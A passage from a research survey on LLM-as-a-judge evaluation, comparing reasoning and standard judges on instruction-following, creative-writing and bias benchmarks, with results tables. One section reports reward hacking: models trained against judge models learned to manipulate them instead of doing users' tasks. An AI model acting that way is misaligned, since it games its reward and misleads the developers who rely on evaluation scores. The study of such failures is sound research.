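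If returning to the instructions is what helps, a standard judge should also improve when its prompt makes it do so. Results from PlanJudge, in which the judge writes an evaluation plan before comparing the answers, support this. With a plan that combined ready-made guidance and an analysis of the request, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 76.5% to 86.8% on LLMBar, well above DeepSeek-R1 without a plan (79.0%) and about level with R1 with one (86.2%). Qwen2.5-32B rose from 67.7% to 75.6%. Ready-made guidance alone raised DeepSeek-V3's score by only 2.5 points and lowered Qwen2.5-32B's by 0.9, so the benefit depended on the judge analyzing the particular request.

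Kev-4B, a decision-only judge that writes no text, was more accurate on LLMBar when it assessed each answer separately. In Subramanian's tests, it judged 71.8% of pairs correctly when asked which answer was better, 79.5% when it scored each answer from 1 to 6, and 81.1% when it used a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Comparing answers directly seems to lead the judge to weigh their general appeal, while assessing one at a time focuses it on the request.

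Qwen3.5-4B and Kev-4B start from the same base model. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B beat Kev-4B's checklist by 3.6 points on LLMBar, which was not statistically significant, and by 15.7 points on JudgeBench. A small judge can apparently get most of the benefit of reasoning on LLMBar from better questions, but it still has to work through a math problem to solve it.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has separate categories for precise and loose instructions. For precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues took requests from real conversations, added one constraint to each and used a program to check the answers. Each item has four answers, one that satisfies the constraint and three that break it. The researchers also checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the answer worse in other ways.

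RewardBench 2's Focus category follows LLMBar's method. A language model slightly rewrote each user's request, and its answers to the rewritten versions serve as the wrong answers to the original request.

Subramanian tested a total of 300 items from the five categories other than ties. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's overall score from 82.7% to 87.8%, a gain of 5.1 points with a standard error of 2.9. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 72.3% to 85.0%, a gain of 12.7 points with a standard error of 3.3. The breakdown by category includes GPT-5.6 only without reasoning, so the closest available comparison is with Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking, a different developer's model. The overall scores equal the unweighted average of the five category scores, which implies 60 items per category, and the standard errors assume that number.

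| Category | GPT-5.6, no reasoning (%) | Opus 5.5, thinking (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 62 | 81 | +19 | 8 |
| Math | 75 | 89 | +14 | 7 |
| Focus | 89 | 91 | +2 | 5 |
| Factuality | 93 | 94 | +1 | 5 |
| Safety | 94 | 88 | −6 | 5 |

The difference between reasoning and standard judges is largest on precise instructions, ahead of math. This order is the reverse of the usual summary, but it makes sense given what the items require. To confirm that an answer never uses a certain letter, a judge has to check every word, and a judge that may output only a verdict can't write out that check.

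The 19-point gap between GPT-5.6 and Opus may not come entirely from reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged without thinking, scored 48% on precise instructions, 14 points below GPT-5.6, so two standard judges can differ by nearly as much. The safety deficit is three or four items, about one standard error, so it could be chance.

Reasoning corrected a net 15 of GPT-5.6's 300 verdicts, which gives a rough idea of its effect within one model. Without reasoning, the model made about 38 errors in precise instructions and math and about 14 in focus, factuality and safety combined. At least one correction would therefore have to be in precise instructions or math, even if reasoning had removed every error in the other three categories. If GPT-5.6 with reasoning matched Opus on focus and factuality and its safety score stayed the same, precise instructions and math would account for 13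 or 14 corrections. The totals don't show how the corrections divide between those two categories.

On focus, Kev-4B scored 93%, slightly above Opus, although it scored only 45% on precise instructions. In the 2025 tests by Malik and colleagues, scalar reward models often scored above 95% on focus, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored 80.5%. Most judges evidently don't need to reason to notice that an answer is off topic. LLMBar's adversarial pairs were made in a similar way but were harder for standard judges than focus was, probably because Zeng and colleagues kept only pairs that a judge had already gotten wrong. Malik and colleagues didn't filter the focus data this way.

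The highest score on precise instructions in the 2025 results, 66.3%, came from the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9%, a difference within the noise for 160 items. Skywork's result was unusual, since the other scalar reward models among the top performers scored between 35% and about 50%. But it shows that a judge can learn to recognise many broken constraints without checking them in writing.

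### A flat result on IFEval

PPE's instruction-following questions come from IFEval, whose constraints a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. In Subramanian's test, GPT-5.6 scored 16 answers one at a time, and reasoning barely helped, although the RewardBench 2 results suggest that it should help with exact constraints. The model's top choice satisfied the instructions 82.0% of the time without reasoning and 84.6% with it, compared with 55.3% for a random pick. Opus 5.5 with thinking reached 87.5%.

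The 2.6-point gain is well below its standard error of 6.8 points, which is large because the test had only 60 prompts. A true gain of ten points would also fit these results. On the coarser scale from 1 to 6, the gain was similar, from 57.1% to 60.3%. GPT-5.6 gained 25.9 points on graduate-level science questions in the same format, so any benefit on IFEval is probably much smaller. DReX-Max, a decision-only judge, scored 86.7% with a checklist, slightly more than GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

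Differences in the constraints may explain why reasoning and standard judges score about the same on IFEval but far apart on precise instructions. Malik and colleagues took their precise-instruction constraints from IFBench, a newer set designed to go beyond the familiar ones. IFEval has been public since 2023, and developers routinely report scores on it, so recent models have probably had plenty of practice with its kinds of instruction. Good performance on other judging tasks also transfers poorly to instruction following. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers, overall RewardBench 2 scores predicted success on IFEval less well than success on most other tests.

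### Writing to order and judging the result

The belief that reasoning does little for instruction following comes partly from research on writing answers, not judging them. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on writing answers to IFEval prompts with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the overall pass rate by 0.55 to 3.52 points. The drop was small because changes in both directions mostly cancelled out, with 10% to 20% of prompts switching between pass and fail.

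Thinking helped the models with counting, overall structure and coordinating several parts of an answer, but hurt them when they had to get details of wording or punctuation exactly right at a particular place. Part of that loss came from changes in the length of the final answer, since the loss was much smaller when comparing answers of similar length. Senthil Kumar found the same gains and losses in four models from another family, Hunyuan, although their overall pass rates moved in the opposite direction.

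Judging is easier than writing in one respect. A writer has to keep to a constraint while also producing a good answer, and may lose track of the constraint during a long stretch of reasoning before the answer begins. A judge only has to check a finished text for breaches, and it can use its reasoning to do that. Huang and colleagues make the same contrast between their results and earlier reports that reasoning models follow instructions badly.

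Grouping categories can also make a gain look smaller. Zhang and colleagues combine RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and its LLMBar pairs into one chat category of 814 pairs. Combining Jayarao and colleagues' chat and hard chat results for Qwen3 4B in the same way gives a gain of about 11 points, which hides the flat result on chat and the large gain on hard chat. Zhang and colleagues name safety and knowledge, not instruction following, as the areas with little or no benefit.

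### Judging several constraints at once

Many real requests contain more than one constraint. *Multi-Crit* tested whether image-and-text judges could apply several stated criteria separately. Larger models gained little from thinking, which the paper attributes to their already applying such criteria without it. This explanation would also fit the LLMBar results, where Qwen3.5-4B gained far more from thinking than GPT-5.6 did.

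Large models still haven't mastered the task. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) had 22 judges rank answers by how well they followed instructions, and compared each ranking with the correct one using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609, while people reached 0.755. If no answers tie, Gemini ordered about 80% of pairs correctly and people about 88%. The leading open models scored around 0.4 or lower (at most about 70% of pairs), and no dedicated reward model exceeded 0.2 (60%).

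These rankings compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. They show much more room for improvement than LLMBar, where GPT-5.6 is within a few points of expert agreement. Judges did worse as the number of constraints grew and as the answers got better. Scoring each constraint separately worked better than comparing two answers as a whole, but judges still missed many violations.

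## Writing quality and human ratings

A judge can search an answer for a forbidden letter, but it can't check whether a poem is moving in the same way, and readers may disagree about that. RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs are a poor test of whether reasoning helps with such questions, because strong judges already get nearly all of them right. They make far more mistakes on pairs of stories, essays and poems, which leaves more room for reasoning to help.

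### How WritingPreferenceBench matches its pairs

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair should be grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length, so that they differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect. The pairs cover eight genres: functional documents such as cover letters, promotional writing, non-fiction, fiction, humor, poetry, scripts and role-playing. One prompt asks for a modern poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a storage cabinet.

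Two writing instructors drafted the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical mistakes, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3, with 2 for competent but predictable writing and 3 for writing good enough to publish. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

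The texts in each pair are less closely matched than this suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. The rejected Chinese texts have an average rating of 1.1, and the guidelines give a rating of 1 to texts with a rigid template, awkward wording or even the wrong language, so some pairs may contain faults that a judge could find by checking. The agreement rule is also weak, because two of any three annotators will prefer the same text unless some of them rate both texts equally.

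### Fourteen judges close to chance

Ying and colleagues asked 14 general-purpose models to pick the better text in each pair and justify the choice. On average the models were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Judge | Reasons at length | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | No | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | Yes | 61.0 | 56.0 |
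| Doubao-1.6-thinking | Yes | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Doubao-1.6-thinking-agent | Yes | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Optional | 57.5 | 52.2 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | Yes | 55.7 | 52.8 |
| Doubao-1.5-Lite | No | 53.7 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 49.3 | 52.0 |
| Doubao-1.6-flash | Optional | 49.3 | 45.8 |
| ByteDance-Seed-1.6 | Optional | 48.3 | 45.5 |
| o3, high effort | Yes | 48.1 | 42.0 |
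| Qwen3-235B | Optional | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Reasoning ability and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.08), but with only 14 judges, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Ying and colleagues also list DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as standard models, although all three reason before they answer. Regrouping them changes little. The eight judges that always reason average 56.6% in English and 52.4% in Chinese, and the other six average 54.0% and 51.3%. Both differences are small compared with the spread within each group.

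Some judges' scores clearly differ from chance, which the average hides. A score near 50% has a standard error of 1.4 points in English and 2.0 in Chinese, so Doubao-1.5-Pro is far above chance, while o3 is four standard errors below it in Chinese. o3's preferences seem to differ fairly consistently from the annotators'. Doubao-1.5-Pro matched 68.7% of the English labels, so most of the other judges have plenty of room to improve. However, Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the texts, so a preference for their own style may have affected their scores.

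Scores vary widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80.0% of the English poetry pairs and 34.8% of the English scripts. The percentages imply only 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so each score has a standard error of 8 to 10 points. Still, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts, which suggests that the judges shared a preference the annotators did not have.

### Reward models trained to reason

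The flat result might apply only to models not specifically trained as judges. To check, Ying and colleagues also tested seven reward models, including three RM-R1 judges that write out their reasoning.

| Reward model | Writes reasoning | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1 | 52.0 |
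| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1 7B, from a distilled model | Yes | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 14B, from a distilled model | Yes | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, from an instruction-tuned model | Yes | 81.8 | 73.3 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging writing may require written reasoning. They report 81.8% for reward models that reason and 52.7% for those that do not, but 81.8% is the English score of a single judge. The other two RM-R1 judges score between 50% and 63%, and RM-Mistral-7B matches the better of them in English without generating any text.

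The order among the RM-R1 judges also counts against the conclusion. The distilled 7B version, which had much more general reasoning training, scored 25 points lower in English than the other 7B version and also trailed on RMB. Skill at solving problems evidently does not carry over to judging prose. The winning judge may owe its score to its preference data. No counterpart was trained on the same data to give only verdicts, so the effect of the data cannot be separated from the effect of reasoning.

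In the table, the English scores of AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of the eight genres, so one set probably contains a copying error. The best judge's score on English scripts is listed as 85.9%, which is not a possible percentage for 23 pairs. That judge's lead is large enough to be interesting, but the result needs to be replicated.

### The same pairs with thinking on and off

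*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) tests Qwen3-32B with and without thinking on 263 of this benchmark's pairs, each judged in both orders. Thinking raised accuracy from 61.6% to 63.9%, or from 60.7% to 63.7% when the prompt included a rubric. It removed 6% to 8% of the errors, but both gains are smaller than their standard error of 4.2 points.

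Thinking did not make the judge more consistent either. Qwen3-32B reversed its choice when the order changed on 16.0% of the pairs without thinking and 21.3% with it, though the increase could be due to chance. On RewardBench's math and code pairs, by contrast, thinking had made a much smaller Qwen3 model far more consistent. A judge that works out a solution can compare the answers with it in either order, while a judge comparing two stories may find new reasons to prefer the other one when the order changes.

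Newer and generally stronger models did no better. GLM-5.1 scored 59.1%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9% and GPT-5.2 52.7%. GPT-5.2 also reversed its choice on 46.0% of the pairs.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B rank scientific survey articles on 41 topics that experts had already ranked. Thinking lowered the model's agreement with the experts from 57.3% to 39.0% on structure and from 61.8% to 45.5% on content. Part of this drop may be due to length rather than worse judgment, because the articles average almost 29,000 tokens and a judge that runs out of space and returns no usable ranking counts as wrong.

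### Ratings of helpfulness and everyday votes

Creative writing is an extreme case, and most human ratings concern ordinary requests. HelpSteer2 contains answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Subramanian had judges score 300 of these answers and compared their rankings with the human ones using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. MT-Bench contains human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and the test used the 313 sampled pairs without a tied vote. JudgeBench scores are included for contrast.

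| Judge | JudgeBench (%) | MT-Bench (%) | HelpSteer2 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, decision-only | 66.6 | 80.2 | 0.315 |
| Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 70.1 | 82.6 | 0.442 |
| pplx-decider 1.2, decision-only | 81.1 | 86.3 | 0.498 |
| DReX-Max, decision-only | 83.7 | 85.9 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | 83.1 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1 | Not tested | 0.432 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 94.7 | Not tested | 0.434 |

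Reasoning removed more than half of GPT-5.6's errors on JudgeBench but did not change its correlation with the helpfulness ratings. Haiku agrees with the raters as well as Opus does, although it scores almost 25 points lower on JudgeBench.

Noise in the ratings does not seem to fully explain the common correlation level of 0.43 to 0.44. Subramanian at first took this level for a ceiling set by noise, but six decision-only judges then scored higher, with correlations from 0.445 to 0.498. Their lead is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap (the best judge's runs from 0.39 to 0.59).

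Two other causes are possible. First, the GPT and Claude judges had to give a whole number from 1 to 6. On the same scale, GPT-5.6 without reasoning gave most PPE answers the same top score. These ties lower a rank correlation and can hide a benefit from reasoning. A decision-only judge returns a probability for each level, which allows a finer score. Second, some decision-only judges may have learned how such raters use the scale, since a larger version of Kev, which was not tested, was trained on HelpSteer2 ratings.

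MT-Bench barely separates the judges. The 14 decision-only judges all score between 80.2% and 86.3% on it, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. GPT-5.6 without reasoning beats Kev-4B by 18 points on JudgeBench but by only 3 on MT-Bench. A gain from reasoning would therefore be hard to detect on MT-Bench, and Subramanian did not run the reasoning judges on it.

PPE's 16,038 user votes would allow a much more precise test, but Subramanian used only PPE's questions with checkable answers, and no published same-model comparison appears to cover the votes. For now, the direct evidence on everyday human preference consists of one correlation from 300 answers and RewardBench's easy chat pairs.

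### How far readers agree

No judge can match every human vote when people disagree. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) measured how much readers disagree about short stories. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories without knowing which models had written them. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model and one by a standard model, both written from the same premise. The readers chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity.

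Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, averaged 0.070. Two readers made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if both had chosen by coin flip.

These figures put a limit on any judge. If a share p of readers prefers one story, two readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best a judge can do is name the more popular story, which matches a reader's choice with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. When readers agree on a fraction a of all choices, the judge's highest possible accuracy on single votes is therefore at most

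1/2 + √((a − 1/2) / 2)

Readers agreed 51.9% of the time on overall preference, which limits a judge's accuracy to about 60%. On empathy, they agreed 59.2% of the time, and the limit is about 71%. A judge that scored 58% on overall preference would therefore be close to the limit, even though its score looks low. It could exceed 60% only by predicting the majority of a large panel, or a particular reader whose taste it knew.

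The readers were probably not answering at random. One chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of the pairs and another in 37%, and for six of the seven, the overall choice closely matched their ratings on at least one of the five qualities. The paper concludes that readers weigh the qualities differently. The match between choices and ratings is weaker support than it seems, because a reader who already has a favourite may rate it higher on everything.

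Readers also disagree more when the texts are similar. Their ratings of the same five qualities were more reliable on an older collection that mixed human stories with the output of weaker models, where averages over five readers had a reliability of 0.60, compared with about 0.27 on the new pairs. As models improve and their texts become equally competent, votes between them should become harder for any judge to predict.

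This limit doesn't explain why most judges failed to predict the preferences in WritingPreferenceBench. Those preferences were predictable, since the benchmark includes only pairs with a clear difference in ratings and at least one judge got more than two thirds of the English labels right.

The story study also tried automatic judges, combining several set-ups of Llama and Qwen models chosen because their scores correlated at 0.644 with readers' ratings of the older stories. On the new pairs, this combined judge scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of 60 cases, while readers gave the reasoning model's stories 55.2% of their votes. Stories with shorter sentences tended to score higher, but the judge also preferred DeepSeek-R1's stories to DeepSeek-V3's in 19 of 20 pairs, even though sentence length hardly differed between those two models.

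The September 2026 version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports results for Llama 3.1 70B as a judge, given ten worked examples, with and without written reasoning before the score. Its average correlation with readers' ratings on the older stories was 0.561 with reasoning and 0.578 without. Reasoning raised the correlation on narrative complexity (0.664 against 0.568), perhaps the easiest of the five qualities to analyse step by step, and lowered it on the other four. With fewer than 80 stories, all of these differences could be noise. On the new pairs, counting ties as half, the judge preferred the reasoning models' stories in 90.2% of comparisons without written reasoning and 77.5% with it, both far above the readers' 58.0%.

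### Training models against each kind of judge

Two judges with similar accuracy may still reward different things when developers use them to train models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests, most of which have no checkable answer. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, stood in for human raters and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some giving only a score and others reasoning first. They then trained three small language models to earn high scores from each judge, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

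Before they were trained as judges, most of the Qwen3 models agreed more with GPT-OSS-120B when they reasoned than when they didn't. Training them on its scores narrowed this gap considerably. In the table below, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, and the last column describes how GPT-OSS-120B scored the language models trained against each judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Scores during training |
|---|---|---|
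| 14B, standard | 0.878 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, standard, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reward only | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reward | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reward | 0.893 | Kept rising |

The standard judges led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its reward without doing the task better. The judge used for training gave almost perfect scores by the end, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores collapsed. Larger standard judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

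A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers did not predict how training against that judge would turn out. Models trained against the 14B standard judge with rubrics collapsed, even though that judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly better than the 8B reasoning judge did. The 4B reasoning judge agreed less than either 14B judge, but the scores of models trained against it kept rising. Similar results on a human preference benchmark therefore can't establish that reasoning and standard judges are interchangeable in training.

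Reasoning alone was not enough, however. The 8B judge trained only by reward also reasoned, but it failed in the same way as the standard judges. The successful judges had first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Versions of the 8B judge that imitated shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of about 980, generally produced models with lower scores.

The rising scores were misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge, and in every one the model manipulated the judge instead of doing what users asked. GPT-OSS-120B still gave high scores even when its instructions were rewritten to guard against this manipulation. The small judges had copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and may have copied its weaknesses too, in which case a model that learned to fool them would also fool GPT-OSS-120B.

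The trick also worked on an unrelated judge. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on harder, more technical prompts. A second Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, again by manipulating the judge.

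Liu, Yu and colleagues warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark, and suggest combining several judges and training them on deceptive answers. Their experiment has no human raters, so it can't show which models people would have preferred at any stage. The reasoning judges looked successful from GPT-OSS-120B's scores alone, and their failure became clear only from reading the answers.

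## EvalBiasBench and answers that only look better

A judge can prefer a wrong answer to a right one just because it is longer or more detailed, without any trick aimed at the judge. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) introduced EvalBiasBench to measure how often this happens. EvalBiasBench is the only accuracy benchmark on which Huang and colleagues found all four of their reasoning judges less accurate than the related standard judges.

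### How the 80 pairs mislead a judge

Park and colleagues ran six judges on existing benchmarks, including LLMBar, and looked for patterns in the mistakes. They tested each suspected pattern on more examples and kept it only if most of the judges did worse on them. Six patterns met this test, but others, such as a preference for bullet points or a friendly tone, did not. The researchers then selected, edited or wrote 80 pairs of answers until they all agreed on which answer in each pair was correct. Neither answer in a pair is more than twice as long as the other, except in the pairs that test length itself.

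In one pair that tests length bias, the user asks for a quick adventure story containing the words "sailors" and "boat". The longer answer, in which Captain Jack and his crew find a treasure map and defeat a dragon, contains neither word. The shorter answer, a plain story about three sailors who take a boat to an island, is correct. GPT-4o chose the dragon story, as did AutoJ and Prometheus 2, two judges that write a critique before the verdict. Both critiques focused on plot and detail and wrongly stated that the story included the required words, an error that a simple search would have caught.

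### Lower scores for reasoning judges

Huang and colleagues, who call the benchmark BiasBench, ran their four pairs of related models on it.

| Standard judge | Reasoning judge | Standard (%) | Reasoning (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.25 | 65.00 | −16.25 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 82.50 | 67.50 | −15.00 | 6.7 |
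| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.25 | 77.50 | −3.75 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 80.00 | 75.00 | −5.00 | 6.6 |

Each item is worth 1.25 points, so the reasoning judges got 13, 12, 3 and 4 fewer pairs right. The first two differences are a little over twice their standard error and are probably real. The two Qwen3 differences could easily be due to chance. All four comparisons use the same 80 items, so their agreement in direction is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate tests would be.

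For the two large losses, the scores by type convert into these numbers of correct verdicts:

| Type | What the worse answer does | Pairs | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Runs longer | 17 | 15, 10 | 12, 9 |
| Concreteness | Adds sources, figures or technical terms | 14 | 13, 10 | 14, 11 |
| Empty reference | Invents a text that the user forgot to supply | 13 | 12, 12 | 13, 12 |
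| Content continuation | Carries on the user's text instead of doing the task | 12 | 10, 5 | 11, 8 |
| Nested instruction | Answers a question inside the user's text | 12 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 |
| Familiar knowledge | Gives a well-known fact or saying instead of what the user asked for | 12 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Huang and colleagues explain that reasoning judges often grade answers against a list of criteria, so a long or specific answer can get too much credit. In one of the concreteness pairs, the user asks whether exercise is good for mental health, and the wrong answer cites a 2019 study and claims that vigorous exercise can cure symptoms. AutoJ's critique listed this answer's structure, specificity and amount of information as strengths, and treated the citation as a sign of accuracy. AutoJ is not a long-reasoning model, but its critique shows how several criteria can reward the same superficial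 feature.

The explanation fits the length and concreteness pairs, which account for 8 of R1's 13 lost verdicts and 6 of QwQ's 12. It fits the continuation pairs less well, which account for another five of R1's and three of QwQ's. The wrong answers in those pairs fail to follow the instruction, yet R1 and QwQ both beat their standard counterparts on LLMBar, which tests judges on instruction following. R1's drop from 83% to 42% on the continuation pairs comes from five verdicts out of only 12, so it may not hold for such answers in general.

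### Planning the evaluation first

Huang and colleagues' remedy is PlanJudge, the planning method they also tried on RewardBench and LLMBar. The plan separates the main criteria from the secondary ones. Besides the ready-made and combined plans, they tested one that the judge wrote itself after reading the request. The BiasBench accuracies, in percent, were:

| Judge | No plan | Ready-made plan | Judge's own plan | Combined plan |
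|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00 | 75.00 | 81.25 | 97.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 82.50 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 93.59 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.50 | 82.50 | 83.75 | 95.00 |

The combined plan raised R1 from 52 correct pairs to 78 and left a gap of less than two points between the standard and reasoning judges in each family. The judge's own plan helped only the reasoning judges, adding 16.25 points to each, enough to match DeepSeek-V3 and overtake Qwen2.5-32B.

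Part of the improvement may come from the instruction included with every plan, which tells the judge not to let length influence its evaluation. The instruction cannot explain all of the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing and Qwen2.5-32B got worse when given it with their own plans.

The near-perfect scores are probably also higher than planning would achieve in ordinary use. The prompt for writing a plan describes the evaluation domain. In Huang and colleagues' ready-made plans for RewardBench, that description covers how the better and worse answers in each category usually differ. A similar description for BiasBench would warn the judge about the trap.

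### Two results in the other direction

Subramanian ran GPT-5.6 on the same 80 pairs. It scored 96.2% without reasoning and 97.5% with it, a difference of one pair. Because the model made only three mistakes without reasoning, reasoning could barely raise the score, but it could have lowered it a lot. A drop as large as R1's would have meant 13 more wrong answers, so GPT-5.6 clearly does not share R1's problem under these conditions.

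Jayarao and colleagues tested length in another way. They took RewardBench pairs with verifiable answers, had another model make the wrong answer longer, and checked whether Qwen3 4B gave the same verdict. Thinking raised the share of unchanged verdicts from 59.45% to 71.89% in hard chat and from 88.28% to 95.06% in reasoning. The average across the two categories rose from 73.86% to 83.48%. Thinking also raised average consistency when the researchers claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers or added a sentence about an assistant's identity.

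### The models, the prompts or the measure

The measure explains part of the conflict. Consistency is not accuracy, and a judge that prefers the wrong answer before and after the change counts as perfectly consistent. A verdict can also change by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice and calculate

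E = CR − RR

CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees the identical prompt again, and RR is the share that stay the same after the change. If a judge keeps 90% of its verdicts on identical prompts and 75% after an answer is lengthened, the added length accounts for only 15 of the 25 percentage points of changed verdicts.

Jayarao and colleagues report no such repetition, but another of their tests can serve as a rough substitute. In it, they added an irrelevant sentence about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

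| Category | Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard chat | Longer wrong answer | 40.6 | 28.1 |
| Hard chat | Irrelevant sentence | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Reasoning | Longer wrong answer | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Irrelevant sentence | 15.6 | 3.4 |

In hard chat, subtracting the second row from the first leaves about 25 points without thinking and 17 with it. Thinking therefore seems to make the judge somewhat more resistant to length, which accounts for 7 or 8 points of the 12-point gain. In reasoning, the longer answer did no more damage than the irrelevant sentence when thinking was off, so the gain there seems to come from greater general stability and have little to do with length. These estimates are rough because the two tests did not use exactly the same pairs.

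The difference between GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-R1 must come from the models, the prompts or both, since both studies report accuracy on the same 80 pairs. Subramanian instructed the judge not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone by themselves, while Huang and colleagues mainly used each dataset's default prompt. Their PlanJudge results show how much the prompt can matter. With the combined plan, R1 judged 26 more pairs correctly, twice the margin by which it had trailed DeepSeek-V3.

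The way a judge has to answer also affects its accuracy. Kev-4B, the small decision-only judge, got 8 of the 17 length pairs right when it compared the answers directly and 16 when it applied a checklist to each answer separately.

A good rubric does not stop every judge from choosing answers that only look better. Claude Haiku 5.5 received the same rubric as GPT-5.6 and also judged without thinking, but it scored only 76.2%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found large differences between model families. Gemini and Llama judges preferred answers with added filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The models' age may also matter. R1 and QwQ were among the first open reasoning models, and the later Qwen3 models lost far fewer pairs with the same prompts, although the difference in average losses is only about 1.7 standard errors.

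The prompt is the best-supported explanation for most of R1's and QwQ's deficit, but their training may have made them so dependent on it. Neither study swapped the prompts by giving R1 Subramanian's rubric and GPT-5.6 the prompt that R1 received. Other evidence makes it unlikely that reasoning harms judging in general. For example, RM-R1 judges with more reasoning training did better on RM-Bench's hard pairs. However, *Multi-Crit* suggests that thinking may amplify biases in larger judges.

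Park and colleagues themselves recommend EvalBiasBench only as a supporting benchmark. Its examples are not very varied, and people wrote some of the deceptive answers in ways that real models might not.

### Emotional rewrites and fake citations

Jayarao and colleagues' tests follow CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a 2024 benchmark that changes one feature of a pair and counts how many verdicts stay the same. Subramanian used CALM's data to test GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning on 150 pairs for each kind of change.

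| Change to the pair | Unchanged verdicts, no reasoning (%) | Unchanged verdicts, reasoning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer cites a fake book | 67 | 71 | +4 |
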